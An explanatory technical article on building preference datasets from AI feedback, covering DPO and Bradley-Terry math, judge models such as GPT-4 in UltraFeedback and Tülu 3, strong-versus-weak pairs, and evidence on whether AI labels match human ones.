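# Building preference datasets from AI feedback: judge models, prompt filtering, strong-versus-weak pairs and repeated rounds

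## What a preference pair is and which choices produce it

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. It can then continue text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further, and much of that training uses comparisons. A developer collects two responses to a prompt (the text a user gives the model) and records which is better. The prompt, the better response (called "chosen") and the other response (called "rejected") form a preference pair. A typical dataset holds tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs.

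People supplied the labels at first, but AI models now supply most of the labels in open projects and also write the responses. A generator is a model that writes candidate responses for the dataset, and a judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or rank them.

The response labelled "better" is only better than the other response in the pair. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that a model can learn from a well-labelled pair even if every response to the prompt is wrong, or every one is correct.

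Comparisons usually come after supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses. SFT needs good responses to imitate, but qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct form. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. A preference pair also lets a developer present a response as an example of what to avoid, which SFT does not.

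### One prompt, four responses

In an invented example that the later steps will use, four generators from one model family answer the prompt "Why does ice float on water? Answer in two sentences." The generators differ in their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is a rough guide to a model's strength.

| Response | Generator | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 billion parameters | Water expands by about 9 percent when it freezes, because its molecules lock into an open lattice. Ice is therefore less dense than the liquid around it, and it floats. |
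| B | 8 billion | **Great question!** Ice floats because of its **density**. Water expands when it freezes, so ice is lighter than the same volume of liquid. The main reason is the air trapped inside the ice. That is why icebergs float! |
| C | 3 billion | Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water. The denser liquid pushes the ice up to the surface. |
| D | 1 billion | Ice floats because it is colder than water. Cold things are lighter than warm things. |

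A careful reader would rank these A, C, B, D. Response B is the longest and most heavily formatted, but it exceeds the two-sentence limit and gives a false cause. Response C is better than B, although it comes from a smaller model. The four responses yield six possible pairs, and a dataset builder may keep all six or only one.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry model

The older way to use preference pairs is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Developers usually make a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number.

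Training it requires a rule that connects scores to comparisons. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected response and $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$. The probability that $y_c$ wins the comparison is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

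The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under this rule.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every response's score changes nothing. As Liu and colleagues point out, this means comparisons can reveal relative rewards but never absolute ones. A single label also doesn't show the quality gap, meaning how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. "A beats C" and "A beats D" look identical in the dataset, although D is far worse than C. The reward model has to estimate the gap from many comparisons.

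In the classic pipeline, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to the SFT model, because a model that drifts too far can exploit flaws in the reward model.

### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the pairs.

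The derivation starts from the objective of the classic pipeline: maximize the reward, minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. That problem has an exact solution. Rearranging the solution expresses the reward through the probabilities of the best possible model, $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

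The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both members of a pair, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and write $s_\theta(y)$ for how far training has raised response $y$ above the reference, on a logarithmic scale. What remains is a margin $u$ and a loss:

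$$s_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad u = \beta\,\big(s_\theta(y_c) - s_\theta(y_r)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(u)].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, normally the SFT model. $\beta$ is a positive number, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset. The margin $u$ is positive when training has raised the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference, more than that of the rejected one.

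The gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, shows what each pair contributes. The derivative of $\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, so the derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-(1-\sigma(u))$, which equals $-\sigma(-u)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-u)\,\big(\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y_c) - \nabla_\theta s_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big].$$

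The bracket on the right raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ scales this update. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero, about 0.12 when the margin is 2, and about 0.88 when the margin is −2, so pairs that the model orders wrongly get more weight than pairs it already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

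In the ice example, the model starts as a copy of the reference, so every margin is zero and "A over C" and "A over D" have equal weight. If training separates A from D quickly, that pair soon has little effect. A mislabelled pair can instead gain weight. Suppose a judge biased towards length and bold type marks B as better than C. If the other pairs teach the model to favour C, the margin on the faulty pair turns negative and its weight rises above one half. The loss also gives high weight to difficult pairs with correct labels, so it does not distinguish them from mislabelled ones.

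The loss also depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject that the chosen response's probability can fall during training, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived what the model converges to when the dataset draws its chosen and rejected responses independently. Write $p_c$ and $p_r$ for the distributions of chosen and rejected responses:

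$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training moves the model toward whatever properties are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Quality is one of these properties if the labels are good, but length or formatting can be another. A property that predicts the label without making the response better is called a spurious feature. Training reinforces spurious features just as it reinforces quality, so the way the pairs are constructed matters a lot.

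### On-policy and off-policy data

In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model that acts. Responses are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them, and off-policy if they came from another model or an older version of the same model. If the 8-billion-parameter model is being trained, only response B is on-policy. Strictly, the data for each update must come from the newest version of the model, but Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the current family of models.

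Ordinary DPO trains on a dataset collected beforehand. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) attributes this practice to the cost and delay of human feedback, and identifies the risk as distribution shift, meaning that the model trains on text unlike its own. Such off-policy pairs can train the model to avoid errors it would never make, while leaving out errors it makes often.

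Off-policy data sometimes works better than on-policy data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on each kind of data. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and one automatic preference model labelled both sets. The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's responses beat reference responses, with a correction for length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 24.6 percent and gained 9.5 points from on-policy data and 3.1 from off-policy data. Zephyr-7B started at 8.1 percent and gained more from off-policy data, 12.7 points against 5.6. Phi-2, a small model, barely changed with off-policy data and lost 1.6 points with on-policy data.

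The order of training mattered too. After Zephyr had trained on the off-policy pairs, further training on its own responses added 12.5 points, while another pass on off-policy pairs added 3.0. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs diverse responses early and high-quality ones later. A simpler explanation could also be that a weak model's own responses include few worth choosing. The main comparison used one benchmark and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact ratios may not hold for larger models.

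### From human annotators to AI feedback

Large-scale preference training of assistants began with paid annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which produced between six and 36 pairs. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. Annotators agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, so even careful human labels are noisy.

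Later the same year Anthropic replaced part of this labour with a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a conversation, two possible responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, such as a request to pick the less harmful response. The model's probabilities for "A" and "B" became the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, while humans still labelled the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. Anthropic wanted supervision that could keep up with more capable systems, and a training goal it could change by editing a short list of principles instead of commissioning new labels. The paper also introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF).

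It was unclear whether AI labels were as good as human ones until Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared them in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one model on AI labels and another on human labels, then asked people to compare each with an SFT baseline. On summarization, people preferred the AI-labelled model to the baseline 71 percent of the time and the human-labelled model 73 percent of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, 88 percent of the AI-labelled model's responses were harmless, compared with 76 percent of the human-labelled model's. These are short, familiar tasks, so the result is weak evidence about subjects where the judge itself is often wrong.

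Cost was another major reason to use AI labels. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* of the same course that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, and an AI label less than one cent. The AI figure can understate the cost of a real project. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that using GPT-4o to score responses to 271,000 prompts for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, cost about $10,000. That is nearly four cents a prompt, with several responses scored for each. At Lambert's lowest human price, one preference per prompt would have cost $271,000.

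AI feedback is also faster to collect than human feedback. Lambert describes a typical human data contract as six weeks of weekly batches, the first of them largely for calibration, and puts the cost of a small order at around $500,000. A team with a judge model can relabel its dataset whenever it changes its mind.

AI preference data costs less than human data, but its errors are different. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. Random errors tend to average out over many pairs, but DPO will learn a judge's systematic biases. Leading laboratories still buy human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage.

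### Four choices

A developer who builds a dataset from AI feedback has four decisions to make, and the ice question shows each of them.

The developer must decide which prompts to keep. If every generator explained ice correctly in two sentences, the pairs would carry almost no signal, and the prompt might not be worth labelling. Developers normally discard some material. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, filtered prompts, then responses, then labels, and kept about a fifth of the samples they had prepared.

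The next choice is which models generate the responses. Four models of different sizes give more varied responses than four samples from the model being trained, but those samples are on-policy data.

The developer then needs a way to choose the preferred response in each pair. A judge can read and score all four responses, but this costs money and introduces the judge's biases. Alternatively, the developer can skip the judge and always mark the stronger model's response as chosen. The result is a strong-versus-weak pair, which Geng and colleagues use to test their hypothesis that a model can learn from the gap between two responses even when both are weak. This rule picks the better response in five of the six ice pairs. It gets the pair of B and C wrong because the smaller model did better there.

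Finally, the developer can stop after one round or repeat the process. A round is one cycle of generating responses, labelling them and training the model, and the updated model generates the responses for the next round. A round differs from a turn, which is one message in a conversation. If the 8-billion-parameter model stops giving trapped air as the cause after the first round, the old pair of A and B corrects a mistake the model no longer makes, and new responses would show what it still gets wrong. Ouyang and colleagues described this kind of loop in 2022, but most of their comparisons came from the SFT models rather than later versions.

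These decisions constrain one another. Model strength can determine which response is preferred only if the two responses come from models of different strength, which rules out pairs written entirely by the model in training. A developer who wants only these on-policy pairs therefore needs a judge, a reward model or some other check on the text itself, and has to run it again in every round.

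## A strong model as judge: from scores to pairs

A common way to build pairs from AI feedback is to have a strong language model rate several responses to each prompt, then pair a highly rated response with a lower-rated one. Many details of current practice come from UltraFeedback, a dataset that researchers at Tsinghua University and several partner institutions released in 2023.

### The UltraFeedback pipeline

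When Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built *UltraFeedback*, open-source developers had few preference pairs to work with. Human labels were expensive, and existing AI-labelled datasets covered narrow tasks. To make UltraFeedback large and varied, the team collected 63,967 prompts from six public sources. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 10,000 each came from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, two sets of AI-written instructions. The FLAN collection supplied conventional language tasks, and TruthfulQA and FalseQA supplied questions that invite false answers. Every example in the dataset is a single-turn conversation.

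The responses came from a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. Four models drawn at random answered each prompt, giving 255,864 responses. The pool deliberately included several sizes of the same model family, because models in a family tend to write in a similar style. If one family always gave the best answers, its style would become a spurious feature. With a 7-billion and a 70-billion-parameter version in the pool, the same style appears in both good and bad responses. Each model also received a randomly chosen instruction, such as to state its uncertainty openly, which made the responses more varied.

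GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- **Instruction-following:** whether the response does what the prompt asks and respects its restrictions.
- **Truthfulness:** whether it agrees with known facts and with the prompt, and does not contradict itself.
- **Honesty:** whether it expresses uncertainty where the model does not know the answer.
- **Helpfulness:** whether it gives the user useful and correct information.

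GPT-4 scored each aspect in a separate request, which contained the prompt, all four responses and a description of every score. For instruction-following, a 1 meant the response was irrelevant, a 3 could mean it met the goal but neglected the restrictions, and a 5 meant it met every requirement. GPT-4 also had to explain each score in writing. Cui and colleagues expected the separate aspects to make the task less ambiguous and the score descriptions to keep the scoring consistent. They showed all four responses together to keep GPT-4 from judging one more strictly than another.

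Four requests per prompt come to about 256,000 requests and just over a million scores. GPT-4 also wrote a separate critique of each response with an overall score from 1 to 10.

In one published example, a user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4, the judge, scored the responses on instruction-following, giving a 3 to Falcon-40B, a 4 to its own response, and a 5 to both LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B. Its stated reason for the two lower scores was a lack of detail. Those were also the two shortest responses, and the user had asked only for the consensus, so the longer ones may not have followed the instruction better.

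### Turning ratings into pairs

Forming pairs requires a single ranking of the responses, so Cui and colleagues averaged each response's ratings on the four aspects. Averaging also reduces ties, because the average of four whole-number scores can take 17 values, while a single score can take only five.

Suppose a competent judge gives the four responses about floating ice these ratings, which are again invented:

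| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (70 billion parameters) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| C (3 billion) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B (8 billion) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| D (1 billion) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

Response B loses points for breaking the two-sentence limit and for the trapped air. Response D keeps to the limit but gets the physics wrong. If the dataset builder always takes the best response as chosen, there are three obvious ways to pick the rejected one:

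| Rejected response | Resulting pair | Gap in mean rating | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst | A over D | 3.0 | D's explanation is false |
| A random lower-rated one | A over B, C or D | 1.8 on average | Depends on the draw |
| The second best | A over C | 0.5 | A explains why water expands |

Pairing A with D, the worst response, gives the label least likely to be wrong. Errors totaling three points across the eight ratings of A and C would be enough to reverse their order, while reversing A and D would take 13 points. But if the 8-billion-parameter model is the one being trained, it may learn little from D's mistake, because it already states correctly that water expands when it freezes. The pair of A and C has two correct responses and teaches a finer point, but its label is more likely to be wrong. It could also teach the model just to write more, because A is longer.

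A over B is the pair that would correct the 8-billion-parameter model's own errors. The random rule produces it one time in three, and the other two rules never do.

A builder can also keep every pair. Four responses per prompt make six pairs, or 383,802 across UltraFeedback. Cui and colleagues used 340,025 of them, about 89 percent, to train a reward model. Most of the rest were probably ties.

However, making more pairs from the same prompts does not necessarily help. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI built DPO datasets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs, all from one set of 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The largest dataset performed about as well as the smallest on average, and results on a few benchmarks fell slightly. This makes sense because the extra pairs only recombine the same four responses to each prompt.

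Ratings also record the quality gap, which a plain label discards. Cui and colleagues kept that information when they trained their reward model, by subtracting a margin $m$ inside the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big).$$

The margin is the difference between the two ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing by the largest possible gap of 4 would make it 0.75 for A over D and 0.125 for A over C. If the reward model already scores the chosen response 1 point higher in both pairs, the factor that scales the next update is 0.44 for A over D and 0.29 for A over C, so training keeps pushing A and D apart more strongly than A and C.

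### Scoring one response, comparing two, or ranking several

UltraFeedback's judge saw four responses at once. A judge can also score each response alone or compare two at a time, and the choice affects the bill:

| Format | Requests for $n$ responses | Four responses | Nine responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | $n$ | 4 | 9 |
| Compare every pair once | $n(n-1)/2$ | 6 | 36 |
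| Compare every pair in both orders | $n(n-1)$ | 12 | 72 |
| Rate or rank all together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are for a single overall judgement. Rating four aspects separately multiplies them by four, so UltraFeedback needed four requests per prompt, whereas scoring each response alone would have needed 16. Requests also differ in size, and one with four long responses costs more than one with a single response.

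Separate scores are easy to collect and extend, because a fifth response needs only one more request. But the judge scores each response without the others to compare it with, so it may be stricter with one than with the next, and a coarse scale produces many ties. Direct comparison works better for small differences, because the judge can look for exactly what separates two texts. But comparisons can contradict one another, with A rated above B, B above C, and C above A. Ranking all the responses together avoids such cycles and needs only one request, but the input is long and the order of the responses can affect the result.

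UltraFeedback offers some evidence for joint rating. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four aspect scores, which GPT-4 gave after seeing the responses together. They trained another on the overall scores from the critiques, which GPT-4 gave after seeing each response alone. Averaged over four datasets of human preferences, the first model picked the preferred response 71.0 percent of the time and the second 69.9 percent. About three quarters of the difference came from one dataset, WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2 and 62.0 percent. The two versions also differ in whether GPT-4 rated separate aspects, so the experiment does not show which change helped.

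A simple check on a pairwise judge is to have it label each pair twice. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) did this in a small project to make a model's writing sound less artificial. A 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts, and the judge labelled 382 pairs in two passes. The judge changed its answer on about a fifth of the pairs, and the project kept the other 307. After DPO on just 89 of these, the model won 18 of 24 blind comparisons on prompts outside the training set, lost two and tied four. With so few comparisons, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

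### The Tülu 3 version

The Tülu 3 pipeline of 2024 kept UltraFeedback's basic design and updated most of its parts. The preference data for the 8-billion-parameter model covers 271,409 prompts, about four times as many as UltraFeedback. Some of these prompts were already in the SFT data, while others came from the same sources but had not been used in SFT. The developers also added formatting and length constraints to some prompts to train the model to follow instructions precisely.

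They also replaced the generators with a new pool of 22 models, including GPT-4o and models of about 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A pool of weak generators limits how good the chosen responses can be. Training on their final data instead of UltraFeedback raised average benchmark performance by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 70-billion one. They suspected that most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than the 70-billion-parameter model they were training.

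The pipeline also included pairs in which one response came from the model being trained, the Tülu 3 SFT model, and the other from a different model. The prompts reused from SFT produced 19,444 such pairs and 96,911 in which other models wrote both responses. Mixing the two kinds gave better average results than using other models' responses alone.

GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects as before. The response with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and the rejected one was drawn at random from those with a lower mean. For the ice question, this is the middle row of the pairing table, so A would be equally likely to be paired with B, C or D.

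About 20,000 pairs needed no rating because the method of building them determined the label. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt so that one of its constraints no longer applied, and a response to the altered prompt became the rejected response to the original. If the original asks for two sentences and the altered version does not, the response will probably be too long for the original.

Geng and colleagues report a cost of $10,000 for the GPT-4o labels. Each prompt has four responses, each rated on four aspects, so this is about a quarter of a cent per rating.

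DPO on this data raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 64.9 to 68.3 on the benchmarks used during development, and from 29.9 to 31.9 on benchmarks the developers had set aside. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.5 to 42.0. The safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2, perhaps partly because none of the rubric's four aspects directly assesses safety.

The developers also changed the training method, adopting a version of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length, partly because both people and AI judges tend to favour long responses. In an early test with UltraFeedback data, the model scored 55.7 after SFT, 55.2 after ordinary DPO and 57.3 after the length-normalised version.

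### Judges and rubrics in 2025 and 2026

Open projects have since moved from a single proprietary judge towards several judges or open-weight ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which builds data for reward models, first used a mix of judges that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3. It later replaced the weaker judges with open models such as Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b. These judges compare two responses, and their instructions are much more specific than UltraFeedback's. Each judge receives the guideline written for human annotators, up to eight labelled example pairs, and notes on the prompt, such as how objective or controversial it is and what a good response should contain.

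Licences are one reason to prefer open models. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese models intended for release under a standard open-source licence, with a reproducible training process. The developers ruled out GPT, Claude and Llama models as sources of training data because their terms of use either restrict training on the outputs or leave the developers' rights unclear. They also rejected public datasets built with such models, even permissively licensed ones, a rule that would exclude GPT-4-labelled datasets such as UltraFeedback.

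Their pipeline is a good example of current practice. The SFT version of the model writes four responses to each prompt, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scores each one. For most prompts, the judge gives each response a single helpfulness score from 1 to 10, covering usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. It scores responses to safety prompts on a separate scale from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

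Three filters then remove doubtful helpfulness pairs. The best response must score above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the other, and the longer response may have at most 1.5 times as many tokens (word pieces) as the shorter. About 155,000 pairs remained for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,000 for the larger one. The models needed separate datasets because each learned from its own responses.

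For the ice question, the rule would select A and D, which differ greatly in quality. But A has 30 words and D has 15, a ratio of about 2, so the length filter would discard the pair. A over C, at 30 words to 23, would pass the filter, but the rule doesn't select that pair. The filter prevents the model from learning that longer is better, but it also removes some pairs in which the longer response really is better.

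### Does the judge agree with people?

The case for paying for a strong judge depends on the claims that its ratings match what people prefer, that a stronger judge leads to a better trained model, and that learning from the judge's comparisons works better than imitating its responses.

Cui and colleagues tested how well GPT-4's judgments matched people's on 400 pairs. Three students and GPT-4 each marked every pair as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7 percent of the time, where guessing would give 33 percent. The students agreed with one another between 55 and 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote more often, 68.6 percent of the time. By this measure GPT-4 could stand in for a typical annotator, although matching annotators who disagree this often is a low standard.

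Averages can also hide large differences between types of prompt. On 266 of these pairs, Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's verdicts on models trained with UltraFeedback. The models' average win rate was 67.3 percent according to GPT-4 and 64.3 percent according to people. However, GPT-4's figure was much higher than people's on prompts from UltraChat (61.0 percent against 46.3) and lower on prompts from Evol-Instruct (57.1 percent against 68.1).

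Judges are least reliable when a response has to be correct. GPT-4 and the students often disagreed on coding, mathematics and logic, and an expert who worked out the right answers reached verdicts close to the students'. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's labels were also significantly less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. A multi-stage procedure for mathematics and multiple-choice questions raised overall label accuracy by 9.75 percent. Both judges are now old, and current models are far better at mathematics, so these error rates are a poor guide to how a judge would perform in 2026.

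AI judges still disagree with people in harder settings, though. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined long responses that cite sources and found that AI judges' preferences differed substantially from people's. Depending on the data, the judges reacted to superficial features such as response length or the year of a citation, or penalized inconsistent citations differently from human readers. The paper recommends writing a rubric for each field and giving judges access to the cited documents, which human annotators have and which a judge needs to check whether a citation supports a claim.

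### Does a stronger judge produce a better model?

Tülu 3 compared five judges on the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, and trained a model with DPO on each set of labels. The average benchmark score ranged from 56.6 with labels from Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with labels from GPT-4o, with Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini in between. Scores for the 8-billion-parameter model varied by about 0.3 points across SFT runs that differed only in random seed, so much of this ranking could be noise. Tülu 3 used GPT-4o largely for its convenience, price and speed.

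All five judges were capable models. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) used a much smaller model, OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters. They took 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained the model on half of them with the human labels. They then removed the human labels from the other half and used the trained model to relabel those pairs.

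After SFT and DPO on the human labels, the labeller scores each response by $\beta s_\theta(y)$, where $s_\theta(y)$ is the quantity from the DPO derivation. The response with the higher score becomes the chosen one, without a rubric or written verdict. A model trained with DPO can therefore serve as a reward model without further changes.

Tao and Li then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the new labels and measured its responses with a large separate reward model. They repeated this with other sources of labels:

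| Source of the labels | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4.63 |
| Trained labeller, 125 million parameters | 4.84 |
| Trained labeller, 1.3 billion | 4.78 |
| Trained labeller, 8 billion | 4.91 |
| GPT-4, prompted without training | 4.52 |

The smallest labeller did better than GPT-4 and about as well as a labeller 64 times its size. Its labels also did slightly better than human labels for trained models of up to 13 billion parameters, for three other model families, and on a summarization dataset. But when GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, models trained on its labels won only about half the time against models trained on human labels, which suggests the two kinds of label were equally good.

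The labeller succeeded even though it agreed with the human labels on only 60.6 percent of pairs. Most of its disagreements concerned responses of similar quality. On average, its chosen response scored 2.27 points higher than the rejected one when it matched the human label, and 0.36 points lower when it did not. Even when it disagreed with the human label, it picked the higher-scoring response 44.3 percent of the time. GPT-4's answers were also less consistent on the pairs where the labeller and people disagreed. Over ten repeated questions, its most frequent answer made up 66 percent of its answers on those pairs, compared with 84 percent where the labeller and people agreed.

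The experiment may understate how much labels matter. Tao and Li also trained a model only on pairs where the labeller disagreed with people, and it reached 4.01, which is 1.79 points above the untrained model. But every model in the study first went through SFT on its chosen responses, which could account for part of the gain. If a model can reach 4.01 on such labels, the gap between 4.52 and 4.91 is hard to interpret.

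The comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't isolate judge strength, because the small labeller had learned from tens of thousands of human labels in the same dataset, while GPT-4 had only a prompt describing what these annotators liked. The method still needs human labels, though perhaps not many. When Tao and Li labelled only one sixteenth of the data, about 6,250 pairs, the trained model scored 4.31, compared with 4.37 with human labels. Most of the evidence comes from short conversations and small models, and a 125-million-parameter labeller would be of little use for finding a mistake in a long proof.

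*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) removes the mismatch between the judge's standard and the test's by basing both on a single "gold-standard" judge. This judge labels about 100,000 items from the Tülu 3 preference data. Smaller judges learn from those labels and supervise the training of other models, which the gold-standard judge then evaluates. Because the gold-standard judge is itself an AI model, the test measures how well a smaller judge can replace it, but not whether people would agree with either.

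One observation suggests that a judge's strength matters more when the choice is harder. The Tülu 3 developers also tried rejection sampling, in which a model writes many responses and a judge picks the best one for further training. They concluded from inspection that this required a strong judge, and that publicly available models often struggled to find the best response. Responses from a single model tend to be close in quality, whereas UltraFeedback's pool contains some responses that are so clearly better than others that even a modest judge can tell them apart.

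### Are comparisons better than imitation?

A developer who can afford GPT-4 as a judge could also have GPT-4 write the responses and train on them with SFT. Generating responses may even be cheaper than judging them, because a judge has to read the prompt and every candidate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses directly in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*.

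They took single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. They trained one group of models with SFT alone, on responses to all the prompts. They trained the other group with SFT on 10 percent of the prompts and then DPO on AI-labelled pairs for the remaining 90 percent. The small SFT share was reasonable because the benefit of more SFT data levelled off quickly in a separate test with Llama 7B.

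Several choices favoured the AI feedback. Each pair contained one response from the model that had written the SFT data and one from the model in training, which worked better than pairing two responses from the model in training. The test was an early version of AlpacaEval, which compared responses with those of an older OpenAI model on 805 prompts. The same model, with the same instructions, judged both the training pairs and the test responses, so DPO trained the models on the same preferences that would decide their score.

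Popular SFT datasets at the time usually came from GPT-3.5, while preference datasets used GPT-4. When GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT data and GPT-4 or Claude judged the pairs, AI feedback often raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT alone, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But SFT alone on the judge's own responses matched or beat this two-stage procedure for every base model, and adding AI feedback after that SFT helped little or not at all. Sharma and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from making up for weak SFT data.

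They used a simplified problem to suggest why. A model chooses among 100 actions, which stand for possible responses. A strong teacher usually picks actions around the 80th percentile of quality, and a weak student picks actions around the 40th. Preference learning sees only pairs of the student's actions, and produces

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{student}}(a)\,\exp\!\big(r(a)/\beta\big),$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward learned from the comparisons. The formula can only reweight what the student already does. An action that the student never takes keeps a probability of zero however good it is, and the learned reward is unreliable for actions that hardly appear in the data. Imitating the teacher moves the model straight to the better region. In this simulation SFT achieved a higher average reward, even though the teacher was far from perfect. The result would change if the student sometimes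 produced actions better than the teacher's typical ones, because preference learning could then find and reinforce them.

But poor responses are only part of the explanation. Sharma and colleagues also swapped the preference data of two models. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1 percent on pairs that included its own responses and 68.5 percent on pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0 percent on its own and 47.6 percent on Mistral's. The swap changed each model's win rate by only 2.6 points, which suggests that the base model mattered more than whose responses were in the pairs.

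The finding also means that UltraFeedback's success does not come from GPT-4's judgement alone. GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 generators, so training on the pairs involves some imitation of a strong model. If every generator was equally likely to be chosen, about 24 percent of the prompts had a response from GPT-4.

The study is limited to one automatic benchmark for general instruction-following, and its judges date from 2023. Sharma and colleagues restrict their claim to AI feedback, and note that preference training on human labels has a well-documented advantage over SFT. People find it easier to compare responses than to write them, whereas GPT-4 can write a good response cheaply. Sharma and colleagues add that AI feedback may still be useful for other goals, such as safer behaviour.

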